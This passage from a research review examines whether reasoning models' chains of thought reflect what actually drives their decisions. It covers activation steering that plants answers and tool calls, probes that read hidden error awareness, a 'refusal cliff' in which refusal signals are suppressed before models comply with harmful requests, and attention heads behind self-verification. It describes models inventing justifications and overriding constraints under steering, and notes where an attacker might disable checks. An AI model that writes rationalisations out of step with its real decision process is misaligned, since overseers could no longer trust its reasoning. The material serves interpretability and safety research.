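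The probe's high score at the start does not prove that the model has already decided. The probe might be detecting whether any listed tool fits the request, a fact about the prompt that the model may not have used yet. In one part of the BFCL test, no listed tool fits any of the requests, so this fact alone would predict many of the decisions.

### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues next added multiples of the probe direction at every token the model generated, to push the model away from answers it had got right. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to the probe direction. The probe direction flipped more answers than the control in every chat model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random vectors affected least.

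They plot the flip rates by steering strength and give no single figure. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, summarises their result as flips in over half of cases. A model reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question would also flip half its answers, so that result would be unimpressive without the control, which levelled off near 50%. The control questions included some that the model had originally got wrong. If those answers were easier to flip, the control rate is too high and the true gap is larger than the plots suggest.

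One of the sports questions asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly judged the sentence implausible. With eight times the "yes" direction added, it claimed in its CoT that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from the stated premises but at least one premise is false. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow, which they call non-entailment. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

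GPT-5-mini sorted the flipped answers, and a random 200 were labelled again to check its consistency. It had first labelled 47 of the 200 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. It labelled the other five as sound reasoning, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. The two sets of labels matched for 81.5% of the sample.

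Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, since the model has to produce a falsehood that fits the conclusion. This is a good argument for the 47 cases, but the 108 cases look more like the output of a model that can no longer reason coherently. The share of these 108 cases rose with steering strength, so general damage to the model probably explains some of the flipped answers.

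It is also unclear whether the steering planted an answer. The vector was present throughout the CoT, so it may have changed the premises first, and the answer may have followed from them. The Messi response would then accurately record bad reasoning. The non-entailment cases count against this explanation because the answer changed while the reasons stayed correct. However, the steering also covered the answer tokens and could have changed them directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. For refusal, Yang and colleagues separated the direct effect of steering from its effect through the CoT, and found that much of the total effect depended on the rewritten CoT.

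Cox and colleagues tried only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and its results were different. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task, including anachronisms. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models depend more on the CoT and less on any early answer.

### Steering the decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded in steering reasoning models. They computed a difference in mean activations just before the chain of thought and applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 requests per cell.

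| Model | When2Call, call suppressed | When2Call, call induced | BFCL, call suppressed | BFCL, call induced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, with CoT | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without CoT | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with CoT | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction that separates true from false statements, taken from an unrelated logic task and similar in size, changed none of the decisions. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it wrote a CoT than when it did not. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in the refusal experiments.

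In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music. The steered model noted the same limitation, reasoned that the volume tool must be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and chose the category that best described the change. The counts below combine results from both steered models and both benchmarks, and include only responses on which the judges agreed.

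| Change in the steered response | Call induced: decision flipped | Call induced: decision held | Call suppressed: decision flipped | Call suppressed: decision held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented support | 108 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Constraint noted, then overridden | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent case for a different action | 1 | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Longer deliberation | 0 | 28 | 29 | 76 |
| Wavering between actions | 4 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
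| No meaningful difference | 0 | 120 | 0 | 119 |
| Total | 161 | 154 | 88 | 199 |

When steering induced a tool call, the model nearly always invented support for it or dismissed a reason against it. The model rarely invented anything when steering suppressed a call, and mostly hesitated or changed course instead. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen3-4B's reasoning kept returning to whether the tool also needed the state's name, and it eventually gave up on the search.

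Part of this contrast comes from the task. A model that calls an unsuitable tool, or one that needs details the user never gave, has to invent something, whether or not steering caused the call. Comparing these responses with the models' ordinary mistaken tool calls would show how much invention the steering added, but the published analysis does not include this comparison. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to see rationalisation.

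### How much a plausible justification proves

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that a CoT may be a misleading guide to why a model acted. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. The researchers changed a decision by adding a vector, so the cause of the change lay outside the written reasoning.
2. The model still wrote a justification for the new decision, and often a plausible one.
3. A plausible justification can therefore appear whether or not the reasoning produced the decision.
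4. A reader who finds a plausible justification has learned little about which of these happened.

How little depends on how often each kind of decision comes with a coherent CoT. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{reasoned} \mid \text{coherent})}{P(\text{settled early} \mid \text{coherent})} = \frac{P(\text{reasoned})}{P(\text{settled early})} \times \frac{P(\text{coherent} \mid \text{reasoned})}{P(\text{coherent} \mid \text{settled early})}$$

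Suppose half of decisions are reasoned and half are settled early, and 95% of the reasoned ones have a coherent CoT. If 80% of those settled early also have one, a coherent CoT raises the probability that a decision was reasoned from 50% to only 54%. If 19% of those settled early have one, the probability rises to 83%.

The 200 sampled flipped answers from the chat models are closer to the second case, since the conclusion followed from the stated premises in only 52. Checking the logic would have exposed most of the flips, and checking the facts would have caught nearly all the rest. These checks will work less well when the planted answer happens to be correct, or when the decision is a judgement call with no false premise to find. Cox and colleagues counted only flips from right to wrong, so their data don't cover those cases.

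Step 3 also generalizes from decisions that researchers planted to decisions that models make early without interference, and strong steering may imitate these poorly. In both papers, the vector is the raw difference between two averages, so adding it once would move the average "no" activation at the end of the prompt to the average "yes". The Messi example added eight times the vector, and the strongest settings in the tool experiments added 12 times the vector, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL.

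Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen and a Llama model, neither of them a reasoning model, on one simple language task each. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between activations with and without the task. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying in the natural activation at the same layer also had almost no effect, so the large vectors were not recreating the state that the model normally reaches. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its model of steering on a similar assumption, that stronger steering moves activations further from their usual range and makes the output less reliable.

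The controls only partly resolve this. In the Qwen model, three other meaningful directions of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one, while a random direction did much worse. Cox and colleagues' direction also outperformed a random vector, but that may show only that the direction is meaningful. The unrelated true-or-false direction in the tool experiments is a better control, but it is only one direction.

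Gentler steering also produced some invented reasons. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered by only twice the difference, defended "telling on people" as whistleblowing, but a model that small also makes such mistakes without steering. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) steers by estimating how likely a behaviour is at each step of the reasoning, before it shows in the text. A direction based on such estimates might be a more natural way to plant a decision.

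The objection weakens the claim that steering reproduces ordinary post-hoc reasoning, but not the narrower claim that a model can write plausible reasons for an outcome caused by something else. Evidence that this happens without steering has to come from unmodified models. When Boppana and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a question about a historical term, their probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

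Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, usually with plausible remarks about the short distance. Turning on chain-of-thought reasoning barely helped. A second language model, trained to describe activations, read "walk" before the answer appeared in 10 of 16 responses that ended in "walk", compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. It also read "walk" in five of six responses that ended in "drive". These samples are small and come from one question, and the model may have reasoned badly rather than justified an answer it already had.

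Models often resist steering or deliberate for longer, which could be taken to suggest that the CoT still influences their answers and decisions. But some of the apparent resistance may be due to weak steering. GLM-Z1-9B kept most of its decisions on When2Call, where the coefficient was at most 12, and on BFCL a coefficient of 10 suppressed only 9% of its tool calls. GPT-OSS-20B resisted answer steering, but its resistance isn't general, since ablation sharply reduced its refusals.

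Models sometimes resist steering, so it does not always determine the decision, but their resistance does not make the CoT a better guide to what does. Of the 105 agreed cases in which suppression led to longer deliberation, 28% ended in a flipped decision, compared with 31% of all agreed suppression cases. These rates are so close that a reader could not tell from the extra deliberation whether the steering had succeeded. The comparison does not test whether models recover because they notice the interference.

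### Tasks that need the chain of thought

When a problem takes so many dependent steps that the model has to write them out, the activations before the CoT cannot contain the answer, so a probe cannot find it there. Planting an answer should also be harder, because the intermediate results the model writes down would keep contradicting it.

Cox and colleagues cite the logic puzzles as support. The table compares how much the CoT improved accuracy, on average across their five chat models, with how well the probes did.

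| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Probe AUROC, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports plausibility | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.69–0.88 |

The two tasks where the CoT barely helps are the two with near-perfect probes, as expected. But the CoT helps about as much on sports as on logic, although the sports probes are much better. Among the logic results, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from the CoT and had the best probe (0.88), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst (0.69). A low AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model works out the answer in its CoT, because a model that is bad at a task gives partly random answers, which no probe can predict in advance.

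The evidence is clearer in larger reasoning models. Boppana and colleagues probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start of the CoT, well before a language model reading the CoT could. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes' accuracy began near chance and rose as the CoT went on. It rose at nearly the same rate as the language model's accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, but the match was looser for GPT-OSS-120B.

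In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only problems that the model could not answer without a CoT. They cut each CoT off after every sentence, forced an answer, and found that confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. That sentence came 13–23% of the way through the CoT for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Where this happened depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This seems to conflict with the findings of Boppana and colleagues, but they saw the earliest answers on easy problems, which Scalena and colleagues had excluded.

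They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the final answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changed numbers came after it. So even on a problem that needs the CoT, much of the text after the jump, including sentences where the model rechecks its work, may have little influence on the answer.

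The evidence on steering is weaker than the evidence on when an answer becomes readable. GPT-OSS-20B's answers about anachronisms were easy to predict, but steering did not change them, so an answer that is readable early is not necessarily easy to replace. In the tool experiments, requests where steering flipped the decision had longer unsteered CoTs on average than requests where the decision held, for both models, both benchmarks and both directions of steering. When Qwen3-4B was steered toward making a call on When2Call, the averages were 420 tokens for flipped decisions and 158 for the rest. If longer reasoning meant that the model needed the CoT to reach its decision, decisions with longer CoTs should have been harder to flip. More likely, the model writes more when a request is borderline, and borderline decisions are easier to change. Neither steering paper ran a proper test, which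 would steer one reasoning model by matched amounts on problems sorted by how much the CoT improves its accuracy.

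## Probe studies of what models register about their errors and refusals

The experiments so far changed a model's activations. A probe only reads them, so researchers can use it on ordinary reasoning, where nobody has planted an answer. Two studies have used probes to look for internal verification, the computation by which a model registers whether its reasoning or answer is right, whether or not this appears in its output. A third tracked a refusal signal through the CoT. All three report information in the activations that the model's output doesn't reflect. Using activation monitoring as a safeguard assumes that such information exists.

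### Predicting whether an intermediate answer is right

A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its CoT, then checks it or tries another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning. The questions came from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and the much harder AIME) and the logic puzzle dataset KnowLogic.

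The researchers split each CoT wherever the model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each piece and compared it with the correct one. The probe received only the last-layer activation at the final token of each piece. It was a very small network, and the best version was often linear.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, it was above 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 questions.

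Accuracy is harder to interpret because most intermediate answers are correct. The 8B model's probe was 80% accurate on MATH, but 77% of the answers in the training data were right, so always predicting "correct" would do nearly as well. The 1.5B model's probe improved more on that baseline, with 84% accuracy when 68% of the answers were right.

The probes were also well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities roughly matched how often the answers were right. The average gap was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 model-dataset combinations. Calibration alone is weak evidence, though, because a probe that gave every MATH answer a 77% chance of being right would be well calibrated but unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

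Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on activations from before the answer appeared. A tenth of the way through a piece, accuracy was worse than always predicting "correct" and about 14 points below its peak of 79%. Their training method gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower plain accuracy, so there may still be an early signal. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, did much worse than one on the reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. However, the reasoning model has usually written several checks by the time the probe reads its activations, and the probe may be picking up the results of those checks.

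Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the 8B model on MATH once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold. This saved 24% of the tokens, with accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% for the full CoT. A stricter threshold saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. At the same token budget, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is right but fails to use this information. The savings show that much of the later text was unnecessary, but they don't show that the model fails to use the signal, because it could use it to choose its final answer and still go on checking.

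### Errors the model does not mention

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models detect their own errors while expressing confidence in their solutions. The main model tested, Qwen2.5-3B, is not a reasoning model. The researchers had it solve MATH problems in numbered steps and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each solution. On 200 new problems, the probe distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five sampled solutions agreed and 0.67 for asking the model how confident it was. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

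A probe on the first step alone scored 0.79, but on a different sample of 89 problems, where a probe on whole solutions scored only 0.80. The gap between 0.95 and 0.79 therefore does not measure how much the score drops when the probe uses only the first step. The 0.95 may also be inflated. Yuan and colleagues limited the length of the solutions, and one that hit the limit before giving an answer would presumably count as wrong. Its last token would come from the middle of a calculation, which a probe could easily learn to detect. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model, so something other than poor reasoning probably caused many of its failures.

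To test whether the errors were visible in the text, they trained a classifier on the words of the first step. It scored 0.59, and they call the difference of 0.20 "genuine concealment". But this classifier uses word frequencies, so it cannot check a calculation. In their own example of a hidden error, the model calculates a farmer's weekly milk by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7, a mistake any reader could see. A fairer comparison would use a language model to judge whether the step is right.

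When a model rates its confidence 5 out of 5 on nearly everything, information about its errors may still reach its output but be obscured by a badly placed scale. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar problem when they asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" did almost as well, at 0.89, but "YES" always scored higher. Moving the cut-off for that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations.

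### Question difficulty, wording and new data

A probe can score well without detecting anything specific to a particular attempt. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question ten times each, answering the easy one correctly nine times and the hard one once. A probe that detects only which question is being answered gives all the easy attempts one score and all the hard attempts a lower one. The ten right and ten wrong attempts form 100 right-wrong pairs. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90, with ties counted as half.

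Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general case as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. A probe that reads only the question scores exactly 0.5 on those pairs, but they may be a small part of the total. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18. If a study has only one attempt per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a very high AUROC could come entirely from difficulty.

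Bulut predicted the correctness of about 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This predictor doesn't use the solution itself, and its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to find differences between attempts at the same problem reached at most 0.556.

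Bulut tested early positions, so these results don't show that a probe at an intermediate answer detects only difficulty. But Zhang and colleagues ran no control for difficulty, and Bulut predicts that one would shrink their scores considerably. Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems. The error score was higher for wrong solutions in four non-reasoning models, with standardised differences of 0.55 to 0.69 in three of them and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. The main model's difference of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if both sets of scores are normally distributed. In the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the score was slightly higher for right solutions, based on 14 problems. Yuan and colleagues did not run this control for the first-step result.

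Comparing attempts at the same question still leaves some confounds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, paired a right and a wrong answer to each question. A probe picked the right answer in 76% of pairs where the wrong attempt committed to an answer first, and in 52% of the other pairs. The probe seems to have been detecting when the model committed to an answer.

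Wording can have a similar effect. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For a 4B model, these features scored 0.95 to 0.97 and the probes about 0.83. Most failures were fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only method, so the probes may partly reflect doubt or agreement that the model had already expressed in its text.

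The probes transferred unevenly to new data. The 8B model's probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss, but the MATH probe scored only 0.63 on logic puzzles. The logic probe scored 0.74 on MATH, where its calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the probe trained on MATH. In the other study, mathematics probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, barely better than guessing. If the probes were reading a general signal for "this is wrong", they should have transferred better.

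Even a reliable correctness probe may reveal little about where the reasoning went wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. None of the probes located the failing step better than a rule based only on the length of the chain of thought.

### Attempts to correct errors with the signal

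Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to turn error detection into better answers. They steered activations away from the probe's error direction. They had the model write several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. They asked it to revise its work. Finally, they patched activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. The table gives the share of correct answers, with separate baselines because the problem sets differed.

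| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering, best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Steering, strongest setting | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe picks one of 12 solutions | 62% (random pick 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random pick 72%, majority vote 75%) |
| Model revises every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Probe picks original or revision | 60% → 60% | 70% → 70% |
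| Model revises only solutions known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Activations replaced by those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Equal blend of the two sets of activations | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". It indicates how well the computation is going, but changing it does not change the reasoning.

Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem failed, even though at least one was correct for about 90% of problems. The weak differences between attempts at the same problem would explain this, since a probe that mostly detects difficulty would give all 12 solutions similar scores.

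*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) got better results with another method. It measured how each model's activations changed from the start to the end of its CoT, compared this change with the averages for 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong solutions, and used this comparison to rank 64 candidate solutions to each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5B reasoning model scored 56.7% by majority vote among all 64 candidates and 70.0% by majority vote among the 16 best-ranked, a gain of four problems out of 30. The gains were smaller for stronger models, and ranking barely helped two models trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. One of those two was a 7B DeepSeek distillation, similar to most of the models that Zhang and colleagues probed.

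### What failed interventions can establish

Only steering and patching changed the activations. Picking a solution and asking for a revision test whether the probe's score is useful, not whether the model uses the same information. Revision hardly helped even when the researchers told the model only about solutions that were actually wrong, so the difficulty there was finding a better answer.

Patching changed the activations but also damaged the model, because the inserted activations came from a solution with different words and did not fit the surrounding text. The 0% accuracy shows that the model could no longer work properly, so it is not evidence about the role of the error signal. In the same experiment, subtracting only the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 47%. Yuan and colleagues count this among the failures. The published rates fit a sample of 15 problems, in which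 case the gain was two problems and could easily be chance.

The steering test has a different weakness, because it used the probe's own weights as the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. In every model, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering, which was closer to the difference in means. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that the detection and steering directions nearly coincide for output format but are about 83° apart for hallucination. Steering along a probe's weights can therefore fail even when the model uses the property that the probe detects.

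A signal can also have effects that accuracy does not measure. A model that registers that something is wrong might recheck its work, hedge or decline to answer without finding the right answer. Sadeghi steered models in the direction of "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often in cases where they had been wrong and uncertain, but steering rarely corrected an answer. That direction would also look merely diagnostic if it were judged only by corrected answers.

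The four failures therefore show only that these methods did not turn a correctness probe into much better answers in two small models that are not reasoning models. A stronger case that the correctness signal has no causal role would require removing the signal without damaging the model, measuring rechecking and hedging as well as accuracy, and showing that the same method works on a signal known to affect behavior. Experiments with a "critique vector" test more directly whether such a direction in a model's activations affects self-checking.

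### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* reports a similar mismatch for safety, in which the activations indicate refusal throughout the CoT but the model then complies. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last-layer activation at the final token before the response, using harmful requests that the model refused as positive examples and harmless requests that it answered as negative ones. They then applied the probe at every position in the CoT and called its output the refusal score.

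In poorly aligned models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the score on harmful requests rose early to a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the CoT. The drop was largest in the deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the CoT short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

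They interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. However, the probe's training examples confound harmfulness with refusal, as do the examples Yang and colleagues used to find their direction. The probe may respond mainly to the harmful subject during the CoT and, when the model is about to answer, to whether it will refuse. The "cliff" would then be partly a change in what the probe measures. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models.

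The controls only partly address whether the probe detects refusals or harmful subjects. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples and also worked on JailbreakBench, but neither test distinguishes the two. The absence of a drop in well-aligned models fits both interpretations, because those models refuse. A better training set would contain only harmful requests, like the one Yamaguchi and colleagues used to derive their original caution direction.

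The method researchers use also affects whether they detect refusal at other positions. *First Token Matters* (2026) converted intermediate activations at the start of the CoT into word probabilities. In the deep layers, openings such as "Okay" were more probable than "Sorry" whether or not the model later refused. Looking only at likely next words can therefore miss a refusal signal like the one Ri and colleagues' probes found at the first CoT token.

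### Suppression heads and a repair

To find the cause of the drop, the researchers applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the closing tokens. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score, and the researchers called these refusal suppression heads. This calculation measures what each head adds directly to the residual stream, but not its effects through later layers.

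They then switched off the heads with the most negative contributions. Removing about 3% brought the share of harmful responses below 10%, from about 32% on JailbreakBench in the two distilled models. This is better evidence than the probe scores because the intervention changed what the models wrote. But it doesn't establish that those heads specifically suppress refusal, since the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads, and a model that was broken or refused indiscriminately would also give few harmful responses. The researchers warn that removing many heads can make the output collapse, that other components may compensate, and that performance on unrelated tasks may suffer.

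Their more practical repair leaves the heads in place. They subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score for each of about 40,000 safety training examples, then fine-tuned the models on the 700 with the largest drops. The table shows results for the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B distillations, in that order.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, JailbreakBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
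| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All examples | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

The 700 examples gave most of the safety gain and reduced accuracy less on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. But the results include no model trained on 700 random examples, so a small amount of any safety data might have done as well. They also don't show whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests, or whether the plateau measures an intention to refuse or only that the model has registered the request as harmful. In either case, an example with a large drop is probably a harmful request that the model is about to answer, which makes it useful for safety training.

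## Intervention experiments on self-checking

The failed repairs by Yuan and colleagues leave open whether models use the information about errors that probes find in their activations. Other researchers have tested this more directly by interfering with self-checking. They have switched off attention heads, steered along error-related directions, and suppressed the passages in which a model rechecks its work. These interventions can stop a model from identifying a right answer, or make it more likely to flag a wrong one. There is much less evidence that they help a model with mistakes it makes by itself.

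### Three attention heads in a number puzzle

A general reasoning model can check its work anywhere in its CoT and in almost any words, which makes the computation hard to isolate. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* by training a model on one task. They used DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning recipe to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can be combined as 40 × 14 / 20 to reach 28.

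Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more uniform. This model learned to write every CoT as a list of attempts, each followed by "(this works)" or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)". The researchers therefore knew where each check happened. Linear probes at that point distinguished solved from unsolved attempts with more than 90% accuracy in most layers.

They used the probes to search the feed-forward networks, whose output at each position is a weighted sum:

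$$\text{output} = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is unit $j$'s fixed vector, and $m_j$ is how active the unit is on the current input. In each layer, they picked the 50 units whose vectors were most similar to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to its "unsolved" direction. In the second half of the model, many of the first group promoted words such as "success", "yes" and "correctly", while many of the second promoted "not" or "failed", often in Chinese.

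Switching off the "solved" units lowered the model's confidence, but "this" was still its most probable next word. Switching off the "unsolved" units as well was more effective, even though they should be inactive when the answer is right. They still have an effect because inactive units in this model have a slightly negative $m_j$ instead of zero. Each one therefore adds a little of its vector in reverse, and the reverse of a "failed" vector often promotes "successful".

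Attention heads supply the signal that activates the "solved" units. When the model had reached the right number, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target in the prompt. Lee and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly their output weights would activate the "solved" units, then switched them off one by one until the check always failed, which took only three heads, all in the same layer.

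The test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. With the three heads turned off, the model nearly always rejected its correct solution and went on trying others. The activity of most "solved" units fell to around zero or below. Other ways of ranking the heads produced larger sets, mostly of 8 to 17 heads, that also disrupted self-checking when turned off. Every set included at least two of the same three heads. The researchers therefore describe the three heads as a necessary part of what may be a larger circuit.

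Disabling the heads makes the model fail to recognize right answers, but does not make it accept wrong ones. To make it do so, Lee and colleagues added the probe's "solved" vector to the activations. With a target of 46, the steered model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" They treated this as a side experiment and published three examples without a success rate. In one, the model wrote "Indeed" after a wrong result and then went back to trying other combinations.

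### Why this check is easy to locate

The CountDown prompt includes the correct result. To check an attempt, the model only has to compare the number it has just written with that result, which is at a known earlier position that attention heads can look up. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification and contrast it with verification that relies on general knowledge. Most reasoning tasks probably need the second kind, since a proof or a diagnosis, for example, comes with no target to compare against. Lee and colleagues do not know which components would carry it out.

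The check also covers very little of what can go wrong. In one published output, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The model first tries 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct, but it miscalculates the result as 113, writes "(not 46)" and moves on. The comparison was correct, since 113 is not 46, but the model did not catch the arithmetic error. Finding the three heads therefore explains only how this model matches a result to a target.

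A general reasoning model was harder to disrupt. The researchers showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B five solved puzzles in the same format and then switched off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads. In most cases the model first rejected a correct solution and then corrected itself with a sentence beginning "Wait". They also tested Qwen2.5-3B before its puzzle training. Switching off all 33 heads disrupted its checks almost every time, counting cases where it later recovered, but switching off only the three heads had less effect. Reinforcement learning may have concentrated an existing mechanism into a few heads. If so, the small number reflects training on one puzzle, and an attacker would probably need to switch off far more heads in a model trained on many tasks.

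### Right answers after uncorrected errors

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on problems that don't state the answer. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the first lines of a chain of thought, ending with an arithmetic error, and the tested model continued from there.

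In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening adds three and four and gets six. The 32B model carried the error through its CoT and concluded that she earns $20. In its final answer, it added three and four correctly and gave $18, without mentioning the contradiction.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. They report that on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the distilled models did this in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH500, the rate of hidden self-correction was 41–59%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error in the CoT, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases.

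They also measured how often the same models recovered from their own mistakes. The table shows the GSM8K results with and without a planted error.

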